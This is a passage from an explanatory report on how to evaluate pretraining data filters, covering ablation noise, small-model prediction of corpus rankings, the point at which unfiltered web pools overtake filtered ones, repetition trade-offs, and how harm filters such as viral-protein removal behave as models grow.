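On this scale, the random seed affects scores more than the choice of questions does in five of the fourteen reported tests, and most of those five have many questions. Adding questions reduces the error from the choice of questions but not the variation between seeds. In a fine-tuning project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the ±3.4-point margin of error implied by its 1,000-question test.

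The relevant error bar depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two finished models needs the error bar for variation across test questions, because the models will not change. Someone claiming that a filter improves models in general must also account for variation across training seeds.

### Comparing models question by question

When two models answer the same questions, much of the random variation from the choice of questions affects both scores equally. Suppose model A answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 430. Treating the scores as independent gives the 3-point difference a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

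Now suppose that 340 questions were answered correctly by both models, 60 by A alone and 90 by B alone. Only the last 150 questions distinguish the models. The standard error of the paired difference is

√[(0.150 − 0.030²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. With the same scores and no further training, the comparison now favours B.

Miller gives a formula that needs only each model's standard error and the correlation *r* between their scores on individual questions:

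SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* SE_A SE_B).

If the two standard errors are equal and *r* is 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.) Models that differ only in one filter should agree on most questions, so pairing is especially useful in ablations. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing the questions and averaging over repeated answers can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

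Pairing does not remove the variation between seeds. In the example, B is probably better than A, but a second pair of models might reverse the result. Researchers can also pair whole runs by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this with three seeds to test a preliminary training stage. The stage improved recall of exact wording in two seeds and hurt it slightly in the third. A study that used only one of these seeds would have had a one-in-three chance of reporting the wrong sign.

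### How often small models pick the better corpus

A precise result from small models is of little use to developers if it doesn't hold for the model they plan to build. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models hold for larger ones. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The corpora include C4, Dolma, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, along with versions filtered using different classifiers and thresholds. Full runs used 100 tokens per parameter, but for all sizes except the largest, the second and third runs stopped a quarter of the way through to save compute.

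The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the corpus that did better with a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds and ten tests. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, and predictions based on models with 150 million parameters were correct about 80% of the time. Training a model of that size takes only about 2% of the compute of the largest, because it has fewer parameters and is trained on fewer tokens.

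An average of 80% is a poor guide to any particular filter ablation. Some of the pairs are as different as C4 and DCLM-Baseline, while others differ only in the threshold of one classifier. Most filter ablations compare close pairs, which are harder to rank. Some of the errors may also come from the target ranking, because the standard deviation between seeds at the largest size was as high as 2 points for some corpora.

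Magnusson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws, curves that extrapolate from several small sizes to a large one. None of the eight versions they tried gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size.

How well small models predicted the better corpus depended heavily on the test. Tiny models already ranked corpora well on ARC Easy, HellaSwag needed much more compute, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was barely predictable even near the full size. For small models, the best predictor was usually the probability assigned to the correct answer, even when the aim was to predict accuracy at the larger size. Accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable, while the probability of the correct answer can rise on questions the model still gets wrong. Using such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of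 comparisons on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests with 0.01% of the target compute. In models close to the target size, accuracy was usually the better predictor.

### Benchmarks that separate models

Magnusson and colleagues traced good predictions to two properties of a test: scores that differ widely between corpora, and scores that vary little between runs. Heineman and colleagues combined the two in a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest difference between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoints, also divided by its average score:

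signal-to-noise ratio = (max |*mⱼ* − *mₖ*| / *m̄*) / (SD of final checkpoints / their mean).

Suppose models trained on different corpora score between 35% and 45% on a test, with an average of 40%, and the scores of a typical run's late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point around 40%. The signal is 0.25 (10/40), the noise is 0.025 (1/40), and the ratio is 10.

Training produces checkpoints anyway, so measuring the variation between them requires no extra training. To see whether this could replace repeated runs, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. Checkpoint noise can therefore help identify unreliable tests, but it should not replace the standard deviation between seeds in an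 error bar. All the checkpoints of one run share the same initial weights and most of the same training, so their scores can be close together even when another seed would give a different score.

The signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy fairly well across tests, with an R² of 0.63 in the main text and 0.57 in an appendix, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. The table shows results for accuracy and for bits per byte, which is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Decision accuracy here measures how well 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

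| Test | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The improvement on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is of limited use to a developer who wants a model that solves problems. *Signal and Noise* defines the comparison using the same measure for small and large models, so the 90% describes how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that probabilities from small models hardly helped to predict which corpus would give the larger models better accuracy on mathematics, so the developer still lacks a test of accuracy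 that takes little compute.

A smaller test can be better than a larger one. A sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions predicted rankings better than all of MMLU, which has about 14,000. Using only 16 MMLU subjects with high ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points compared with using all 57. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven subjects would fall into both groups by chance, so this evidence is weak.

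The ratio also depends on which models researchers use to calculate it. Including a model trained on a very poor corpus can greatly increase the signal without making the test any better at distinguishing two good filters. For a filter ablation, a more informative ratio is the smallest difference that would affect the developer's decision divided by the standard deviation between seeds.

### Training settings that reverse a ranking

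Ablations normally use the same training settings for every dataset, so that only the data differs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the best dataset can depend on those settings. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM-Baseline gave better loss and benchmark scores with one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both with a slightly higher rate. They averaged each result over three seeds.

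Their explanation starts from a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

−η *a* + η² *b*.

Here *a* measures how much learning from the dataset improves predictions on the held-out text, and *b* reflects the curvature of the loss, which makes large steps less effective. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, while dataset B has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.080 with A and 0.075 with B. At 0.2, it falls by 0.12 with A and 0.14 with B. Both rates are fair to both datasets, but an experiment that used only one would not show that the better dataset depends on the rate.

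Developers usually tune a large model's settings to suit its data, so Wang and colleagues argue that a dataset should be judged by the best result it can achieve after tuning. Tuning every small model too would require many more runs. They instead propose training the small models with a learning rate η 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The term with η² then becomes negligible, and the ranking depends mostly on *a*.

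They tested low learning rates for the small models on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and larger models was below 0.75. With rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for three families of small model. They also proved that low rates preserve rankings in a simplified kind of network if it is wide enough.

The largest models Wang and colleagues tested had 1 billion parameters, and no run repeated any text, so the study did not cover filters strict enough to force repetition. Their explanation also implies that at a very low learning rate, datasets rank mainly by their similarity to the held-out text, so the choice of that text is especially important. For an ablation of one or two filters, running each condition at two or three ordinary learning rates is a more direct check.

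### The best of many filters

Trying many filters and reporting the best one exaggerates its benefit. Suppose a developer tests ten filters that have no effect, and each model's score has a standard error of 1 point. The best of the ten scores will exceed the unfiltered model's true score by 1.54 points on average. The average is 1.16 points with five filters, 1.87 with twenty and 2.51 with a hundred. If each filter were tested independently with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive among ten filters would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

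If all ten filters share one unfiltered baseline model and that model scores 1 point low by chance, every filter will appear 1 point better than it is. Training several unfiltered models is therefore a better use of compute than training another model for each filter.

The same selection effect exaggerates the benefit of filters that do work. If true effects are spread around zero with standard deviation τ, and chance adds an error with standard deviation σ, the expected true effect of a filter with a measured gain *g* is

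*g* × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

assuming that both follow a normal distribution. When τ is 0.5 points and σ is 1 point, a measured gain of 1.5 points corresponds to an expected true gain of only 0.3.

A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten filters and an overall level of 5%, each filter is tested at 0.5%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after correction. The correction must count every filter the developer tried, including the failures, which papers often omit.

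Retraining the winning filter gives a better estimate of its gain. The developer trains new filtered and unfiltered models with fresh seeds and leaves the original scores out of the new average. The luck that helped the filter win is not expected to recur in the new runs. With *k* runs per condition and a standard deviation σ between seeds, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/*k*). Madaan and colleagues measured a σ of 0.80 points on ARC Challenge, so three runs per condition give a standard error of 0.65 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point would take about ten runs per condition. On HellaSwag, where scores vary much less between seeds, three runs per condition are roughly enough to detect a gain of half a point.

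Retraining with new random seeds doesn't show whether a filter's gain depends on the particular questions in a benchmark. If the filter happens to keep pages that help with those questions, every new model trained on the filtered data will benefit from them. Confirming the gain therefore also requires benchmarks that weren't used to choose the filter or its threshold. These should test the same ability in a different way, because a gain on one science test that disappears on another is weak evidence of better scientific knowledge.

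### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence estimates are an attempt to predict the effect of a document without training another model. Researchers take a trained model and calculate how a small increase in one document's weight during training would have changed some measure *f*, such as the model's loss on a particular answer. The usual approximation is

influence of document *z* ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*).

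The gradient ∇ℓ(*z*) describes how the loss on the document changes with the parameters, and ∇*f* does the same for the chosen measure. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which adjusts for how sharply that loss curves in each direction. For a model with 100 million parameters, *H* would have 10¹⁶ entries, so every practical method approximates it.

An influence formula estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight, while a filter ablation with a fixed token budget measures the combined effect of removing many documents and training on others instead. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between giving a document slightly more weight, removing it, and replacing one mixture of text with another, and warns that an estimate for one change does not justify a conclusion about another.

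Adding up the scores of single documents can also miss redundancy. If 20 pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may have an influence near zero, although removing all 20 would remove the fact from the training text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this among the limits of its influence estimates. The researchers checked the method by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed, and they caution that the scores still don't predict the size of the effect of retraining.

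The standard check on estimates made without retraining is the linear datamodeling score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results of training models on many random subsets of the training data. The score measures only whether the estimates put the subsets in the right order, so it can be perfect even if every predicted effect is ten times too large. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) calculated it with 100 subsets that each kept half of the training text, and predicted each subset's result by adding up the scores of its parts.

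Random halves of the training data are a lenient test of whether a method can predict a filter's effect. If a subject appears on only 20 pages, the chance that a random half contains none of them is about one in a million. The test therefore almost never covers the removal of every page on a subject, which is the case that matters most for a harm filter. A method could score well and still fail to predict what such a filter does.

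Controlled retraining also raises doubts about what makes a document influential. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on small models, using grammatical patterns and factual knowledge as targets. High-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the target pattern or fact. A developer who based a filter on reading the top-ranked documents could therefore target the wrong feature.

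Matlin and colleagues describe a case in which removal largely failed. Coalson and colleagues (2025) estimated which documents made a 160-million-parameter model toxic and retrained it without them. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents lowered it by 33%, but worsened perplexity by 21% and the LAMBADA score by 13%. The document scores reflected common function words and stray tokens in harmless text as well as real toxic passages.

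The estimates became much more useful when Coalson and colleagues applied them to tokens. They corrected for influence on non-toxic text, selected dense clusters making up about 2% of tokens, and trained the model to avoid predicting them. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Selections made with the small model also worked for larger ones, but only on the same text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites work by Khaddaj and colleagues (2025) that also found that training data has correlated effects on small and large models.

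Influence estimates are thus better suited to suggesting filters than to replacing ablations of them. In the toxicity study, the document scores looked usable until Coalson and colleagues retrained the model without the top-ranked documents. Matlin and colleagues propose using influence estimates to find a property that makes text useful or harmful, then testing a filter for that property on a new corpus. They would compare it with simpler filters given the same total resources, including the compute spent on the influence estimates. Their paper contains no new experiments, so it is still unclear whether the estimates justify the resources they require.

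## Whether a result holds with more compute

A filter that wins in a small ablation can lose in a large training run, even if the small result was not due to chance. One reason is that the large run may use up the filtered text. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so an ablation with a budget of 30 billion uses less than 1% of it. To train on 30 trillion tokens, the developer must either make about eight passes over the dataset or add worse text that the filter rejected.

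### Training on the whole pool

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026, Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compare datasets by the best model each can produce, however much compute that takes. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods able to exploit more computing eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. The value of a dataset *D* is

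L*(*D*) = min over *M* and *N* of ℓ(*D*, *M*, *N*),

where *M* is the number of parameters, *N* the amount of training and ℓ the resulting loss. The researchers estimated this minimum by training models of many sizes for many different lengths, until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. They also tuned weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that makes a model less likely to memorise repeated text.

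Their pool was the raw text behind DataComp-LM, 240 trillion tokens that Common Crawl collected before 2023. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each sample, which kept the relative sizes of filtered and unfiltered text realistic. On the smallest sample they tested five filters from the DataComp-LM pipeline. The last column is calculated from the retention rates.

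| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules, which include the three filters above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

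The main measure was average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a collection of machine-written texts). All three are cleaner than raw web pages, which should favour the models trained on filtered text.

The crossing point is the amount of training at which a model trained on the unfiltered pool overtakes one trained on a filtered version. A 15-million-parameter model trained on the pool for up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs, did not catch up with models trained on any of the four looser filters' output. At 330 million parameters or more, training on the pool eventually beat training on all five filtered versions, and it did so earlier for larger models. The lowest loss in the experiment, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool. Results on three benchmarks were much noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

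The comparison with DCLM-Baseline looks unfair because 14 million tokens is very little for a model of this size. So Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. Training on the pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

When the researchers ranked the datasets by loss at each level of compute, the pool went from worst to best as compute increased. This makes small ablations hard to interpret, because a team that stopped at low compute would have measured the ranking correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion about a longer run.

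Mohri and colleagues write in their abstract that "the best data filter is no data filter", but their experiments show only that five existing filters remove text that a large model could have used. Keeping everything counts as a filter, so the best possible filter can't do worse than no filtering. A filter that removed only spam might still beat the full pool, and Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible subsets.

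### Adding junk to the pool

Mohri and colleagues tested how bad text can be before it does harm by adding two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool. One was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was further Common Crawl pages with their words shuffled. In the most extreme case, they added eight times the pool's size in shuffled text, so only about a ninth of the training text was intact.

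Shuffled text and random strings both raised the loss of the smallest model, but the damage shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, adding shuffled text gave a lower loss than the pool alone at every amount except the largest. The gain probably came from the shuffled pages being new to the model. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". The experiment shows that a large model can extract information from disordered text, but it is weaker evidence that disorder is harmless. Random strings carry no such information. The harm from adding them mostly disappeared as models grew, but they gave no clear benefit.

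Training with shuffled text did hurt predictions at the start of a document. The model trained this way lost its advantage on the first token, where no earlier text indicates whether the words to come are in order. The researchers do not expect larger models to overcome this, but consider it unimportant for most uses.

Text that reads normally and is false should be more damaging, because a model has no way to set it apart. A simplified calculation in the paper shows when filtering would help. Let *p* be the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, *t* the share of right examples that the filter keeps, and *f* the share of wrong ones that it keeps. Filtering then reduces the loss on that answer by

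−log(*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*/*t*).

Suppose *p* is 0.9. A filter that keeps half of the right examples and a quarter of the wrong ones reduces the loss by about 0.05. A much stricter filter that keeps 2% of the right examples and 3% of the wrong ones increases the loss by about the same amount. Filtering helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones, and it can't help much if nearly all the examples are already right.

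To check how often web pages are wrong, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to four MMLU subjects and had a language model judge them. In every subject, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. But few people have a reason to publish falsehoods about astronomy or college biology. The ratio could be much worse for medical cures or investment advice, which the check did not cover.

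### The estimate of 10³⁰ operations

Larger pools need more training to reach the crossing point. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool needed about one epoch to overtake text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules when the pool held 670 million tokens, three epochs at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. That is roughly 0.7 billion, 6 billion and 100 billion tokens of training, so a pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, the smallest pool reached a crossing point but the largest did not. The crossing point is a demanding standard, because the unfiltered pool had to beat the best loss that the filtered text reached with any amount of training.

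Mohri and colleagues used these measurements to estimate how much compute it would take for the full 240 trillion tokens to beat the RefinedWeb version. They got about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. Since training takes roughly 6*MN* operations, the estimate implies the following runs.

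| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 training tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

The two estimates agree on compute but describe models that differ tenfold in size. Their agreement is also a limited check, because both start from the same fitted curves. Each estimate uses at most five data points, one per model size, and a straight line can easily fit so few points well on a logarithmic scale. The reported R² of more than 0.99 measures that fit, not the accuracy of the prediction. Some of the crossing points are themselves predictions, because when a run ended before the pool had caught up, the researchers extended its loss curve to estimate when it would.

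The estimate is also more than a billion times the compute at which the 1-billion-parameter model reaches its crossing point on the largest pool, about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The paper puts the largest known training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of the estimate, and cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Even if the estimate is right, it applies to runs much larger than those developers are now planning filters for. It also covers only RefinedWeb's rules, so it doesn't give a threshold for DCLM-Baseline or any newer filter.

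The experiments differ from a real training run in several ways that could move the threshold, including how often they repeat the data. The latest crossing the researchers observed came after about 122 epochs, and beyond 100 epochs the loss sometimes began to rise again even with tuned weight decay. If a model starts to get worse before the pool catches up, the crossing never happens. Larger models need fewer epochs to reach it, but no experiment shows that this continues for models thousands of times larger.

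The full web also contains many duplicate pages, while a small random sample rarely includes two copies of the same page. When Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, built DCLM-Baseline from 20 times as many archive files, the share of near-duplicates rose from 33% to 83%. Doubling the tokens in a pool therefore yields much less than twice the distinct text. Having less distinct text could lower the threshold, since smaller pools cross earlier, but repetition within the pool also wastes training. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) studies this waste in models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues do not expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but they can't test this with their small samples.

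The age of a pool also matters, because one that ends before 2023 contains little AI-written text. The researchers say it is unclear whether a larger share would do harm. They also trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and did no annealing or instruction training. Either kind of later training could reduce or reverse the pool's advantage.

Mohri and colleagues concede most of these limits. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, and they accept that a model trained on the whole pool may learn some rare falsehoods. They also point out that synthetic training text could change the result. If poor web text helps because it contains useful information, adding good synthetic text would only postpone the crossing. If it helps mainly by discouraging memorisation, synthetic text might discourage it more effectively.

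### Repeating good text or admitting worse text

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reported the same trade-off earlier, in models trained to match pictures with captions. The training pool held 128 million pairs, and a popular filter kept the 10% whose picture and caption matched best. When training used 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

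Their explanation is that text or images lose value each time a model trains on them again. In their formula, error falls in proportion to *n* to the power *b*, where *n* is the number of samples and *b* is negative. Better data has a *b* further from zero. After *k* repetitions the exponent shrinks to

*b* × (1/2)^(*k*/τ),

where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. The best tenth of the pool started with a *b* of −0.18 and a much weaker tenth with −0.10. After about four epochs, another pass over the best tenth was worth less than a first pass over the weaker one. On one set of image tests, the best policy was to keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that.

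The numbers may not carry over to language models. This kind of training compares every picture in a batch with every caption, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Goyal and colleagues also note that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool.

Fang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion for language models. They compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with a single epoch of RefinedWeb, which is ten times as large and contains it. With equal total training, the repeated, stricter dataset gave better scores at every compute budget they tested. This result depended on increasing the weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten epochs from 48.9 to 52.3, while a single epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text scored 55.0. An ablation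 that kept the usual weight decay for both datasets would have made the stricter filter look worse than it is, because raising the weight decay recovers much of the loss from repetition.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is the closest independent test of unfiltered text. It compared one pass over the raw DataComp-LM pool with 32 passes over the filtered DCLM-Baseline. With 80 million parameters and 1.6 billion training tokens, training on the raw text gave the lower loss. The filter keeps about 2.4% of the pool, so matching one pass over the raw pool would take about 42 passes over the filtered text, and using 32 slightly favoured the filtered text. When the number of passes was equal, however, more strictly filtered text was always better. The researchers concluded that a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both extremes.

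These results are compatible, because the experiments fixed different budgets and so repeated the text different numbers of times.

| Experiment | Passes over stricter text | Passes over looser text | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, fixed training budget | 10 | 1 | Stricter |
| Goyal and colleagues, 128 million samples | 10 | 1 | Stricter |
| Goyal and colleagues, 640 million samples | 50 | 5 | Looser |
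| Jha and colleagues, fixed training budget | 32 | 1 | Looser |
| Mohri and colleagues, 1 billion parameters, 10-billion-token pool | Best of any number | More than about 10 | Looser |

The more strictly filtered text gave better results when repeated ten times and worse results when repeated 32 times or more. The models and data differ too much to establish a general limit, but the results are consistent with stricter filtering helping less as repetition increases. Fang and colleagues expect the same of their own result when data is much scarcer than compute, with heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline doing worse than a couple of passes over RefinedWeb.

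*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, between runs with fixed compute and runs with a fixed amount of distinct text and unlimited compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds runs limited by model size. The smallest model of Mohri and colleagues seems to be an example. More training lowered its loss, but it was too small to benefit from the extra text as the larger models did.

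As training runs grow, a strict filter will run out of new text long before a loose one. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion of the pool's 240 trillion tokens. A run of 30 trillion tokens could use RefinedWeb text without repeating any of it, while DCLM-Baseline would need the eight passes mentioned above. Developers are therefore likely to have to choose between strict and moderate filters well before they have to choose between moderate filters and none.

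Researchers can also repeat some documents more than others. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen from a sample of 280 billion. The models scored 41.2 when the best documents were repeated up to five times and weaker ones less often, 40.4 with about three copies of every selected document, and 34.1 with a random selection that kept the dataset's natural duplicates. The difference between the first two scores is small enough that it could be chance, but both are far higher than the score with natural duplicates.

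The architecture affects how soon repetition becomes a problem. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Jha and colleagues found that repetition began to harm these models at about four passes, compared with eight for dense models that used as many parameters per token. The mixtures of experts were better than the dense models when all the text was new, but worse at 32 passes. This sensitivity to repetition could make loose filters attractive earlier, since the filtered text runs out first. But the runs in the 10³⁰ estimate also repeat the unfiltered pool, up to 42 times, so the sensitivity could equally prevent the crossing. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

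### Matching repetition in a small ablation

A small ablation normally draws fresh text from a large filtered dataset, which biases it towards strict filters. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes the general problem that a large run repeats its scarce sources many more times than a small run, even if both use the same mixture of sources.

The remedy is to shrink the data pool in proportion to the training budget, as Mohri and colleagues did. If the planned run will train on 30 trillion tokens and the filter leaves 3.8 trillion, a test run of 30 billion tokens should use only 3.8 billion filtered tokens, repeated eight times. The pool for the unfiltered test run should also be 1,000 times smaller.

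Matching the number of passes may still not be enough. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repetitions for code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text increased with model size when the training budget grew in proportion. A test on a small model would then make repetition look worse than it will be for the large one. Jha and colleagues found that larger models overfitted sooner, which suggests the opposite. In their main experiments they repeated the whole dataset, while the other study repeated selected domains within a mixture, where new text from other domains may limit the harm from repetition.

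Filter rankings can stay stable as compute grows if the filtered text is not about to run out. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) screened 12 combined filters in runs of 42.8 billion tokens and reports that their order was consistent with results from larger runs. This is useful evidence, but the order could still reverse once training starts to repeat the filtered text.

Most developers still filter their data, though some are loosening their filters selectively. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for 245 billion raw web pages. The pipeline's developers found that widely used rules, at their standard thresholds, removed much good technical writing. They divided the pages by subject and filtered each subject separately. This keeps more text but still removes some, a middle course that the results of Jha and colleagues support.

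### Harm filters and larger models

The finding that large models extract more from poor text has two opposite implications for harm filters, which are meant to prevent learning. Removing harmful text becomes more worthwhile because a large model would learn more from it, but the model would also learn more from any harmful text the filter missed.

Scaling studies so far mostly measure the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford found that the gap in medical knowledge widened as their language models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. The most detailed study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, examines protein language models. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learn to fill in hidden ones. They could help design dangerous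 viruses, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured the correlation between a model's ranking of mutation effects and laboratory results. The table shows how much that correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest.

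| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The gap on viral proteins widened with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. The filtered models also improved, by about 36% as much (95% interval: 13% to 60%). An ablation would show a growing benefit from the filter even as the filtered models became more capable on the proteins the filter was meant to withhold. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, a large filtered model could reach it despite the growing gap.

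The average also hides large differences between virus families. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The retrovirus figure comes from only six laboratory datasets and the influenza figure from nine. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on this test, so the growth in the average is weak evidence about most other viruses.

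Retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. This took at most about $80 of computing for the largest model, though the cost rose with model size. Larger models also needed a larger share of their original training to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues note that Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models. It is therefore unsettled whether filters become relatively harder to undo as models grow.

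These experiments are a weak test of what happens when a filter misses text. Databases record which organism a protein comes from, so the researchers could remove nearly the whole target, and their widest filter also removed closely related proteins from other organisms. Web pages have no such labels. In the earlier hypothetical pool with 10,000 harmful documents, a filter with a recall of 98% misses 200. In a pool 100 times as large, a filter with the same recall misses 20,000, twice as many as the original pool contained before filtering. The model then trains on far more harmful text, and each additional epoch repeats it.

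A larger model might turn those 20,000 documents into dangerous ability, but this is a conjecture. The result with shuffled pages makes it more plausible, because it shows that large models can learn from fragments that small ones can't use. But lower loss on ordinary web text doesn't show that a model can produce a working laboratory procedure, and the missed documents may all repeat the same few harmless facts. Rathi and Radford come closest to testing the conjecture. They added random errors to the labels behind their token filter, in models of up to 521 million parameters, and found that even a few errors made an accurate filter much less effective. In larger models, removing more text could make up for a poor classifier, but it did more damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep.

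A larger model might also use the harmless science left in its training data to work out what a filter removed. People discovered those facts once, so a capable enough model could in principle do so again, but this too is conjecture. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous text and how this changes with scale. It also observes that filtering has had more lasting effects when it covered a whole field of science or engineering than when it covered a niche topic. Models filling small gaps from related knowledge could explain this, but so could incomplete filters.

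To separate the two routes, researchers could train models of several sizes on text with a known target completely removed, and others on text with 1% or 5% of the target left in. If large models recovered the knowledge only when some of the target remained, missed text would be the problem, and better classifiers would help. If they recovered it even after complete removal, the filter would have to cover neighbouring subjects too, which would remove more useful knowledge. The target would have to be harmless, such as a set of invented facts that appear nowhere else, because it is almost impossible to verify that a real subject has been completely removed from web text.

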